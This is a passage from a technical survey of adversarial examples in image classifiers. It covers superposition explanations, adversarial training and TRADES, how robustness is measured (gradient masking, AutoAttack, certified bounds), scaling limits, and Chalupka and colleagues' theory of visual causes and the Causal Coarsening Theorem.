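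In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea on a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 units and reconstructs them. The network stores more features when each one appears less often in the data. Across 30 such networks, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, apart from a dip where the network stored features in pairs of opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and networks trained without it had about twice as much interference between features. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so something besides the amount of superposition also affects robustness.

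To study a real network, Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet18, a common ImageNet classifier, that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks of different sizes. Because nobody can measure superposition directly in such a network, they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's output from a few features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for more robust classifiers, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. Attacked images also activated more features. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under projected gradient descent, though the one-step attack barely changed it. However, Ilyas and colleagues' account would also predict more accurate reconstructions, because a network that no longer uses non-robust features has fewer features to reconstruct. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they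 could not change superposition in a real network to test whether its robustness would change as a result.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, came closer to that test by controlling the width of a layer. They began with an artificial task in which each input holds some evidence for every class and the correct answer is the class with the most, so the true class of a perturbed input is easy to compute. They passed the input through a linear layer with fewer dimensions than classes and derived the best perturbation from the directions the network had learned. Perturbations found by projected gradient descent matched this prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random directions gave 0. This agreement is to be expected, because in a linear network the predicted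 direction is the gradient that the attack follows.

They also found that when the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored each class at right angles to the others, and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial example. Any change that altered the network's answer also altered the true class. Whether an attack on one network transferred to another depended on how similarly the two had arranged their features. When the inputs were uncorrelated, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations in the data forced nearly identical arrangements, and 98% transferred.

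Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer just before the output of image classifiers. For each attack, they used the overlaps between class directions to predict how the perturbation would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target, and compared these predictions with the actual changes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two was 0.89 when the layer squeezed the ten classes into two dimensions, but 0.16 when it had ten dimensions. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. Strong weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's weights small, had a similar effect to the narrow layer. As it reduced the number of dimensions that the network effectively used from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

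The low values are a problem for the theory. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers have plenty of room for ten classes in their last layer, and attacks still reduce their accuracy to zero. Interference between class directions therefore can't explain most of their vulnerability, although interference in earlier layers might. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

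### Which explanations fit together, and what each implies for a remedy

Most of these accounts describe different parts of the same process. Linearity explains how thousands of tiny changes add up, regardless of which patterns the weights respond to. The wrong-label experiment shows that the weights respond partly to patterns that predict the class in ordinary photographs. Superposition may explain why a pattern that belongs to one class also changes the score of another. Shamir and colleagues connect their geometric account to the feature account by matching non-robust features with directions off the image surface and robust features with directions along it.

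The remaining disagreements affect which remedies should work. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the fragility to the pattern itself, which a small change to the image can reverse. Stevinson and colleagues think the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how its direction overlaps with the directions that decide the class. If they are right, giving a network more dimensions per feature should make it more robust even when the data stay the same, and strong weight decay may make it less robust. Storing fewer features should also help, but Gorton and Lewis expect this to reduce the network's capacity.

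If the feature account is right, extra room would not be enough. More photographs of the usual kind would not be enough either, because the fragile patterns predict the label in those too. Training would have to break the link between these patterns and the label, which would probably lower accuracy on unaltered images because the patterns carry real information. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that robust models will need human priors, meaning explicit information about which features people care about. One way to supply it is to ask people to label altered images, as Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt proposed. But Nakkiran's examples suggest that this would leave some vulnerability, which cleaner labels and less overfitting might reduce.

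The dimpled manifold model implies that a classifier can resist small perturbations only if its training set includes images that lie off the surface of natural images. Adversarial training adds such images. According to Shamir and colleagues, this only deepens the dimples, whereas Ilyas and colleagues think it makes the network learn different features. If the dimples are the main cause, training on new realistic pictures would do little against small perturbations, however varied their content. The two-spheres result implies that reducing errors on ordinary data would improve robustness, but slowly, and the MNIST comparison shows that real classifiers could become much more robust before reaching the limit set by their error rate. If linearity alone were the cause, making networks less linear should help. Goodfellow and colleagues did find that radial basis function networks, whose units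 respond only near a stored pattern, resisted attack better, but they are harder to train, and later attempts to make classifiers less linear have not made them more robust.

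## Adversarial training and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from worst-case perturbed images with their original labels, is the most reliable known way to make a classifier resist small perturbations. It requires no theory of why the errors occur and no human annotation beyond the existing training labels. A causally motivated method would be worth switching to only if it made classifiers more robust, or equally robust with fewer resources.

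### The training objective

Where ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images, Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The attacker solves the maximization inside the brackets, and the defender solves the minimization outside them. The label y stays fixed, on the assumption that no perturbation within the budget changes what people see in the image. If the worst loss for an image is below about 0.69, the correct class keeps more than half of the probability under every permitted perturbation, so none of them can change the network's answer.

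Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training uses a short run of projected gradient descent instead. With the settings that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used for CIFAR-10, a single training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 training images with their labels.
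2. Alter each image with ten steps of projected gradient descent, each of size 2/255, within the budget of 8/255.
3. Hold the altered images fixed and compute the loss on them with their original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the parameters, and adjust the parameters slightly to lower it.

The network has now changed, so the old perturbations may no longer fool it, and the next step has to compute new ones. Mądry and colleagues used Danskin's theorem to justify holding the images fixed in step 3. At the true maximum, the slope of the worst-case loss with respect to the parameters equals the slope of the ordinary loss on the worst image. Ten gradient steps rarely reach the true maximum, so in practice this is an approximation.

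Bartoldson and colleagues, like many others, used a variant of the loss in step 3 called TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). It keeps the ordinary loss on the unaltered image and adds a second term:

L(θ, x, y) + β · maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ).

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another. It is computed as the sum over classes c of p(c | x) · ln[ p(c | x) / p(c | x + δ) ], and is zero if the perturbation leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a network gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1 before the attack and 0.6 and 0.4 after it, the divergence is about 0.23. If the attack instead swaps the original probabilities, the divergence is about 1.76. The added term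 doesn't contain the label, so it penalises any change in the network's probabilities, even if its original answer was wrong.

The weight β sets how much accuracy on ordinary images the trainer will give up for stability. A higher β usually lowers clean accuracy and raises robust accuracy. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6 on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, but robust accuracy stayed between 70.7% and 71.3% and peaked at β = 3.

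### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

Clean accuracy can be measured by counting correct answers. Robust accuracy is harder to measure, because an image is safe only if the classifier answers correctly under every permitted perturbation, and there are too many to try. A successful attack shows that the image is not safe, but a failed attack may just have been too weak. The share of images that survive an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, which is how *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) treats it. Further attacks can only lower this bound.

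*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), the documentation of a public leaderboard for defences, gives an example with one adversarially trained network and 50 test images. The network classifies 46 of the unaltered images correctly. It classifies 29 correctly when attacked with plain projected gradient descent, 27 when the attack adjusts its own step size, and 26 when that second attack is also run with another loss. The measured robust accuracy falls from 58% to 54% to 52%, although the network is the same throughout.

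The gap can be much larger. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a network with 51.31% robust accuracy under 50 steps of projected gradient descent and 42.43% under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. The gap is often small for networks with thorough adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues found a gap of about one percentage point for the 40-step attack they used in their scaling experiments.

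### False robustness from masked gradients

Some defences do well in tests because they spoil the attacker's gradients. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient of the loss is zero almost everywhere and a gradient attack can't tell how to change the pixels. But pushing the right combination of pixels across their rounding thresholds may still fool the classifier. Besides steps like rounding, which have no useful gradient, *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) lists gradients that vary at random and gradients that vanish or explode.

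Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how to get around each kind. For the rounding defence, an attacker runs the real rounding step to get the network's answer, but computes the gradient as if that step had returned its input unchanged. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. They examined nine defences from one conference whose designers claimed, without proof, that they withstood attackers with full access. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training.

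Researchers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry (2020) examined thirteen more defences from leading conferences, whose inventors had tried to test them this way, and circumvented all of them. Researchers who want their defence to work have a reason to stop testing once a few attacks have failed.

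RobustBench lists three published CIFAR-10 defences with clean accuracies between 89% and 94% but robust accuracies of 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%. Two more, Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, have robust accuracies of about 36.5%, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) found signs of gradient masking in both. The plain adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues is older than either and has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, close to the 45.8% they reported under their own twenty-step attack.

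### AutoAttack, and attacks made to measure

Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to provide a strong standard test with no settings to tune. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their step sizes automatically. One of these raises the usual loss, and the other raises a ratio of differences between class scores, which doesn't change if a network multiplies all its scores by a large constant. The third attack searches for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the network's outputs, so masked gradients don't stop it.

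A fixed set of attacks can miss errors that an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defense, would find. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes classifiers with an extra convolutional network in front. Fifty steps of projected gradient descent with five restarts lowered their accuracy by only a few percent, but a variant of BPDA fooled them nearly every time. Attacks that don't use gradients, such as Square Attack, also worked until the experimenters combined several of these classifiers into an ensemble that picked among them at random. They estimate that such ensembles would nearly match the record accuracies under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, yet have almost no accuracy under an adaptive attack.

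Croce and colleagues try to keep such cases off their leaderboard through its rules. Defences must generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness when classifying, and solve no optimisation problem for each image. Croce and colleagues also accept results from adaptive attacks and rank defences by the lowest robust accuracy known. Adaptive attacks have lowered the scores of some defences near the top. MeanSparse, a defence that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features, raised the AutoAttack score of Bartoldson and colleagues' best network from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack using BPDA lowered it to 73.10%. Another defence adds a block based on differential equations to an existing network that scores 66.56%. With the block, the network scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but perturbations computed on the network without the block lowered this to 64.20%. By the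 best measurements available, both additions therefore made their networks slightly less robust, although AutoAttack alone would have shown clear progress.

### Certified guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof, for each image, that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer. The share of images that are correctly classified and have such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy. One way to get a proof is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If a pixel may lie anywhere between 0.47 and 0.53 and its weight is 2, its contribution lies between 0.94 and 1.06. Repeating this through all the layers gives a range for each class score. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the image is certified. The ranges quickly become too wide to prove anything, because the calculation doesn't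 account for the fact that a layer's inputs can't all take their worst values at once, so networks usually need special training to keep the ranges narrow.

RobustBench lists one network with a proof of this general kind. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies within that 0.4-point range. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, less than half that of the best networks without proofs.

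Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed an approach that works for larger networks, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It classifies many copies of an image with added random noise and takes a vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class gets a share p of the votes, no perturbation shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

in L2 length can change the winner. As in the two-spheres limit, Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. The guarantee has a small chance of error, because one has to estimate p from a limited number of copies. It also falls well short of the L2 length of 1.74 that the usual L∞ budget allows on CIFAR-10.

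### The best current results

In April 2026, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was still 73.71%, achieved by Bartoldson and colleagues. Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the leaderboard is no longer a complete record. In 2025, Wu and colleagues reported a higher robust accuracy with a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. They trained their largest model for 10,000 passes on a mixture of real and synthetic images.

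| Test images and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | Top RobustBench entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | Largest vision transformer | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | Largest vision transformer | 97.00% | 86.06% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | Largest vision transformer | 82.45% | 44.07% |
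| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | Ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | Top RobustBench entry | 78.62% | 59.68% |

ImageNet also has a better result outside the leaderboard. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes adversarial training of a very large transformer on DataComp-1B, a collection of web images, and reports an L∞ robust accuracy 11.4 points above the previous record. That would put it at about 71%.

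Most of the improvement since 2017 has come from larger networks and more training images, many of them synthetic. Wu and colleagues measured the effect of the extra images using one mid-sized transformer and a 40-step attack. When trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, the transformer had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% robust accuracy. When synthetic images made up nine tenths of the training data, clean accuracy rose to 94.40% and robust accuracy to 73.77%.

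### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more of the same would solve the problem. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images from generators of different quality, and fitted a formula to the resulting losses under attack:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants to estimate from the data (this β is unrelated to the one in TRADES). As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E. B and E depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. The fit predicted the losses for two generators they had left out, and they used it to choose smaller networks and more images than earlier teams had used. One network with 79 million parameters beat the previous record-holder, which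 had 267 million, using no more computation for training.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic images. Reaching 90% would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors, while their record network took just over 10²¹ operations. Extrapolating a curve across nine orders of magnitude is risky, and a better training method would change the formula's constants, so the 90% is best treated as a forecast for current methods.

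They then tested how well people classify attacked images. AutoAttack had made their best network misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it got wrong without an attack. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions of these images. If they had classified the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. On the 2,629 images alone, their average accuracy was about 64%, which was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, they counted an image as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer matched their labels. For 39% of those, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

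Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. So part of the apparent gap between networks and people comes from the test itself, but a gap of 17 points remains. The estimate for people is rough, because all the human judges worked on the project and they misread more than a tenth of the unaltered images, so the attack didn't cause all their errors. The 90.46% figure also isn't a robust accuracy for people in the usual sense, because AutoAttack searched for perturbations that would fool the network, not ones that would fool a person.

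Progress since then fits the forecast of slow growth. Wu and colleagues gained 2.8 points by training their largest transformer five times as long, and beat the record of Bartoldson and colleagues by 1.3 points.

### What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel compared 186 networks from RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks and found an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet under L∞ budgets, and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. For about half of the networks, no clean accuracy had been published for an ordinarily trained network of exactly the same design, so Bunzel used a related design. With exact matches only, the average loss is 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 7.9 on CIFAR-10. The loss has shrunk as training sets have grown. The transformer in the table above has a higher clean accuracy than RobustBench's ordinary network, but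 the ordinary network is smaller and was trained on far fewer images. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers reach 99.5%.

Adversarial training also requires much more computation. Each of the ten attack steps needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, and Bartoldson and colleagues put the computation for a training step at nine times the usual amount. Training with a one-step attack takes much less computation, but it can fail badly. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports that a network trained with the one-step fast gradient sign method had 61.58% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255. At 8/255, it had 84.89% clean accuracy but 0.00% robust accuracy, because it had learned to withstand the one-step attack without becoming robust to others. Newer one-step methods avoid this failure at 8/255, but their robust accuracy remains low.

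Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks trained against L∞ attacks and found an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 points, a measure of how much their robustness depends on the norm the attacker uses. Changing the network's design can reduce this weakness. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced the layer that cuts an image into patches with a few convolutional layers, among other small changes. These changes improved robustness to the L∞ attacks used in training, and improved robustness to other kinds of attack even more.

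The evidence is mixed on whether adversarial training helps with fog, blur and other corruptions that no attacker has optimised. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy simulated fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three networks trained against L∞ attacks managed 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Averaged over many types of corruption, however, adversarial training helps. One strong L∞-trained network on their list reaches 82.82%, against 73.46% for the ordinary one. Robustness to corruptions and robustness to attacks therefore need to be measured separately.

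### What a new defence should show

A paper that claims a defence should state the norm and budget, and report the clean and robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network of the same design, trained on the same images for the same time. Without that comparison, the effect of extra data can be mistaken for the effect of a better method. On RobustBench, a ResNet-18 trained without additional images has 52.48% robust accuracy, and a close variant trained with 100 million synthetic images has 58.50%. Many new methods claim gains of about this size. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for instance, reports a gain of 4.99 points on a combined measure for an adversarially trained ResNet-18, with a modest loss of clean accuracy.

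Some quick checks can expose masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs, and *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) gives an example of a network that passes the checks. An attack that takes many small steps should lower accuracy more than one that takes a single large step, and accuracy was 44.83% under the first and 76.81% under the second. Perturbations computed on another network should lower accuracy less than those computed on the network itself, and they left it at 70.13%. Accuracy should keep falling as the perturbation budget grows, as it did from 44.83% at 8/255 to 8.12% at 64/255, and it should reach zero when the attacker can change the pixels without limit. Random guessing shouldn't find errors that the gradient attack missed, and a search of 100,000 random points around each image that survived the attack found none.

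That network passed all five checks, but AutoAttack still lowered its accuracy from 44.83% to 39.43%. So a defence also needs the full AutoAttack test, followed by an adaptive attack on whatever is new in the defence. If the defence processes images before classifying them, the attacker should replace that step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. If the defence is random, the attacker should average over the randomness. If it builds on an existing network, the attacker should try perturbations computed on that network. People other than the inventors should run these attacks too, which requires the inventors to publish the trained network and its code. It also helps to show a sample of the successful attacks to people who don't know the labels, since some of the answers counted as errors may be correct.

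## Visual causes and spurious correlates

Adversarial training doesn't require anyone to know which features of an image its label depends on. In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) began by asking what those features are. Their theory applies to anything that responds to images, such as a person naming a digit, an animal or a single neuron, and they treat adversarial examples as only one application. Causal inference usually starts from a list of candidate causes, such as smoking or air pressure. An image comes only as pixels, so they first had to define what a cause in an image could be.

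### Observing an image and manipulating it

The image I is one of a finite set of possible images. The response T is either 0 or 1, and could record whether a person answers yes to the question "Does this image contain the digit 7?" The hidden variables H are the facts about the world that produced the image. Some of them may also influence the response by a route that bypasses the image, and these are confounders. The probability of image i occurring together with a given response is

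P(T, I = i) = Σ P(T | i, h) · P(i | h) · P(h), summed over all states h of the hidden variables.

Chalupka and colleagues assume that the response comes after the image and that the image doesn't depict it, so the response can't cause anything in the image.

A manipulation, written man(I = i), changes the pixels to those of image i and leaves the world alone. Painting rain clouds into a photograph, for example, doesn't make the street wet. The response therefore has two different probabilities for the same image:

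P(T | I = i) = Σ P(T | i, h) · P(h | i) when the image occurs naturally,

P(T | man(I = i)) = Σ P(T | i, h) · P(h) when someone has put it there.

The two formulas differ only in how they weight each state h of the hidden variables. The first uses the probability of h given the image, because a natural image is evidence about those variables. The second uses the overall probability of h, because the experimenter chose the pixels of the manipulated image, so it provides no such evidence.

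### The bar example

Chalupka and colleagues illustrate the difference with black-and-white images that may contain bars. Two hidden, fair coins, H₁ and H₂, are tossed independently. If H₁ lands heads, the image contains a vertical bar, a full column of black pixels, at a random position. If H₂ lands heads, it contains a horizontal bar. The response T depends on the horizontal bar and directly on H₁, but not on the vertical bar. Without a horizontal bar, the probability that T = 0 is 1 if H₁ landed tails and 2/3 if it landed heads. With a horizontal bar, the probability is 1/3 for tails and 0 for heads.

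In natural images, a vertical bar appears exactly when H₁ landed heads, so we can infer the coin's result from the bar. If an experimenter paints the bars, H₁ still has a ½ chance of being heads, regardless of which bars are in the image. The probability of T = 0 is then ½ · 1 + ½ · 2/3 = 5/6 without a horizontal bar and ½ · 1/3 + ½ · 0 = 1/6 with one.

| Image | Probability of T = 0, natural image | Probability of T = 0, manipulated image |
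|---|---|---|
| No bars | 1 | 5/6 |
| Vertical bar only | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Horizontal bar only | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Both bars | 0 | 1/6 |

Both bars help predict the response in natural images, but only the horizontal bar changes the response when an experimenter adds or removes it. Natural images alone could not have shown this difference, because a vertical bar never appears in them when H₁ lands tails.

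In Chalupka and colleagues' example, the horizontal bar is more strongly correlated with the response than the vertical bar is, although they say the two correlations are equally strong. Among natural images, the probability of T = 0 falls from 5/6 to 1/6 when there is a horizontal bar, a difference of 2/3, but only from 2/3 to 1/3 when there is a vertical bar, a difference of 1/3. Their more general point, that a feature can predict a response better than the response's cause does, is correct. If the two differences were swapped, the vertical bar would be the better predictor in natural images, but painting one into an image would still have no effect on the response.

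### Definitions of the cause and the correlate

The observational partition divides the set of images into classes with the same natural probability of the response. Images i and j belong to the same observational class if

P(T | I = i) = P(T | I = j).

The causal partition does the same with manipulated images, so i and j belong to the same causal class if

P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j)).

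The bar example has four observational classes and two causal classes. The visual cause C of the response is a variable that indicates an image's causal class, which here depends on whether the image contains a horizontal bar. The spurious correlate S distinguishes the observational classes within a causal class, and here it is the presence of a vertical bar.

Together, C and S contain everything in the image that helps predict the response, so P(T | I) = P(T | C, S). Chalupka and colleagues prove that no other summary with this property has lower entropy, so none is more compact. For the bars, C and S carry two bits of information, while the pixels of a 10 by 10 image could carry up to 100.

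In *Causal Macro Variables*, Eberhardt uses a medical example to explain why a causal class should contain only images with the same effect. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Advice to lower total cholesterol is ambiguous because the result depends on which kind falls. If both kinds had the same effect, their sum would be an unambiguous cause. A class of images with different effects would be ambiguous in the same way, while splitting a class whose images all have the same effect would add no information about that effect.

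*Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) argues that this standard sometimes merges states that an agent has practical reasons to distinguish, or separates states that the agent would do better to merge. For instance, two images with response probabilities of 0.500 and 0.501 belong to different causal classes even if the difference doesn't matter to anyone.

What counts as a visual cause also depends on the response, so there is no single correct list of the features in an image. The sight of a barometer's needle may well cause someone to pack an umbrella, even though the needle doesn't cause rain. Chalupka (2017) adds, in the doctoral thesis *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation*, that an insect may respond to brightness, edges and motion where a person responds to faces and objects.

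### Pixels constitute features

Chalupka and colleagues hold that the horizontal bar causes the response, but that the pixels do not cause the bar. Pixels constitute a feature, just as atoms constitute a table. If one thing causes another, it must be possible to change them independently, at least to some extent, and nobody can add a bar to an image without changing its pixels.

For this reason, they distinguish manipulating an image from intervening on one of its features. An intervention on the visual cause, written do(C = c′), replaces the image with one where C has the value c′ and S keeps its old value. In the bar example, this means adding a horizontal bar while leaving any vertical bar in place. Such an intervention isn't always possible, because C and S can depend on the same pixels, as they do if C is the average brightness of an image and S is the presence of certain shapes.

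The formal definition of S makes this unnecessarily hard because it numbers the observational classes within each causal class in an arbitrary order. Suppose S = 1 meant "no vertical bar" in images without a horizontal bar, but "vertical bar" in images with one. Adding a horizontal bar while keeping S at 1 would then require adding a vertical bar as well. Chalupka and colleagues avoid the problem in their example by defining S directly as the presence of a vertical bar.

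S also doesn't always capture all the misleading information. Suppose that every image is either all white or all black, and that the probability of white is 0.8 if a hidden fair coin lands heads and 0.2 if it lands tails. The probability of T = 1 is 0.2, plus 0.2 if the image is white, plus 0.4 if the coin landed heads. Changing an image from black to white raises this probability from 0.4 to 0.6. Among natural images, it is 0.28 for black and 0.72 for white. Both partitions have the same two classes, so there is nothing left for S to distinguish. The colour is a cause, but its effect looks more than twice as large in the natural data as it is. Chalupka and colleagues describe a case of this kind and conclude that one can't always separate the causal part of an image from the merely predictive part.

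### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

Existing data are enough to find the observational partition, but finding the causal partition directly would require an experiment on every image, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels. According to the Causal Coarsening Theorem, the causal partition is almost always a coarsening of the observational partition, which means that it may merge observational classes but never splits one. In the bars example, four observational classes merge into two causal classes. "Almost always" means that the exceptions have measure zero, just as a line within a square has no area.

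If the theorem holds for a problem, one experiment per observational class is enough. For the bars, an experimenter would pick one image from each of the four classes, show each often enough to estimate the probability of the response, and merge the classes whose estimates agree. Every other image has the same effect as the representative of its class, so every image in the original data gets a causal label, and a network can learn from those labels.

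In an appendix, Chalupka and colleagues give examples where the theorem fails. One has three possible images and a hidden variable that is 0 with probability 0.457. For the first image, T = 0 has probability 0.123 if the hidden variable is 0 and 0.321 if it is 1. For the second image, these probabilities are 0.883 and 0.094. The first image occurs together with a hidden 0 in 47% of cases and the second in only 17%. Among natural images, the probability of T = 0 is therefore 0.228 for both:

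0.47 · 0.123 + 0.53 · 0.321 ≈ 0.17 · 0.883 + 0.83 · 0.094 ≈ 0.228.

When an experimenter manipulates the image, the hidden variable is 0 in 45.7% of cases for either image, and the probabilities become 0.230 for the first image and 0.455 for the second. An experimenter who tested only the first image and assumed the second had the same effect would underestimate the second's effect by about half. Chalupka and colleagues had to tune the numbers carefully to produce this coincidence.

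The theorem's conclusion would also fail in the bar example if the two bars were equally correlated with the response. With these coins, the correlations are equal only if images with just a vertical bar and images with just a horizontal bar have the same natural probability of T = 0. If that probability were 1/2 for both, the two kinds of image would form one observational class, but under manipulation the probability would be 3/4 for the vertical bar and 1/4 for the horizontal one.

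### A corrected theorem and its proof

The theorem in the 2015 conference paper was wrong, and Chalupka credits Jiji Zhang with finding the error. It fixed an observational partition and stated that almost all models consistent with that partition have a causal partition that coarsens it. But two images share an observational class if they satisfy a single equation, and when there is confounding, most ways of satisfying that equation give the images different effects under manipulation. The causal partition would then fail to coarsen the observational one in most of these models.

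The corrected version holds two other things fixed, the causal partition and the confounding partition. The confounding partition groups two images together if, under every state of the hidden variables, one is as probable as the other. For all but a measure-zero set of the models with these two partitions, the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational partition.

In the proof, Chalupka describes each model by three lists of probabilities: P(T = 0 | h, i) for the response, P(i | h) for the image, and P(h) for the hidden state. The proof keeps the first two lists fixed and varies the third.

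1. Images i and j have the same causal effect if Σ P(h) · [P(T = 0 | h, i) − P(T = 0 | h, j)] = 0. If any of the differences in brackets is not zero, almost every choice of P(h) violates this equation. The causal classes therefore stay the same for almost all choices.
2. Now let i and j have different causal effects. They share an observational class only if P(j) · P(T = 0, i) = P(i) · P(T = 0, j), and both sides of this equation are polynomials in the values P(h).
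3. A polynomial equation that fails for at least one choice of P(h) fails for almost all of them, so finding one such choice is enough.
4. There are finitely many pairs of images, so the exceptions for all pairs together still have measure zero. Integrating over the first two lists extends the result to all models with the given partitions.

How much this helps an experimenter depends on why images fall into the same observational class. One experiment per class is safe if the images in it share both their effect on the response and their relation to the hidden variables, but not if their probabilities agree only by coincidence. Chalupka assumes that such coincidences don't happen, and admits that measure theory can't justify this, because exact equality of two response probabilities also has measure zero. The assumption rests instead on a belief that nature contains high-level causes, such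 as the presence of a bar, that work the same way in many different images. The theorem assumes that such causes exist, which is plausible for bars and digits.

Even where the theorem holds, observational classes with nearly equal natural probabilities are hard to tell apart. If images with only a vertical bar had a natural probability of 0.51 and those with only a horizontal bar 0.49, they would belong to different classes, but distinguishing them would take roughly 10,000 observations of each. The natural probability is also undefined for an image that never occurs naturally, which matters for adversarial examples.

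The theorem covers discrete variables. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) extends it to continuous ones by sorting their values into bins.

### When the effect is unknown too

So far the response has been a yes or no that the experimenter chose in advance. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) generalises the theory to cases where the effect must also be found in raw data, such as recordings from many neurons. Two images belong to the same class if manipulating them leads to the same distribution of recordings. Two recordings belong to the same class if both are equally likely for every manipulated image. The original proof for this case relied on the flawed theorem, and Chalupka's thesis restates the result with the corrected conditions.

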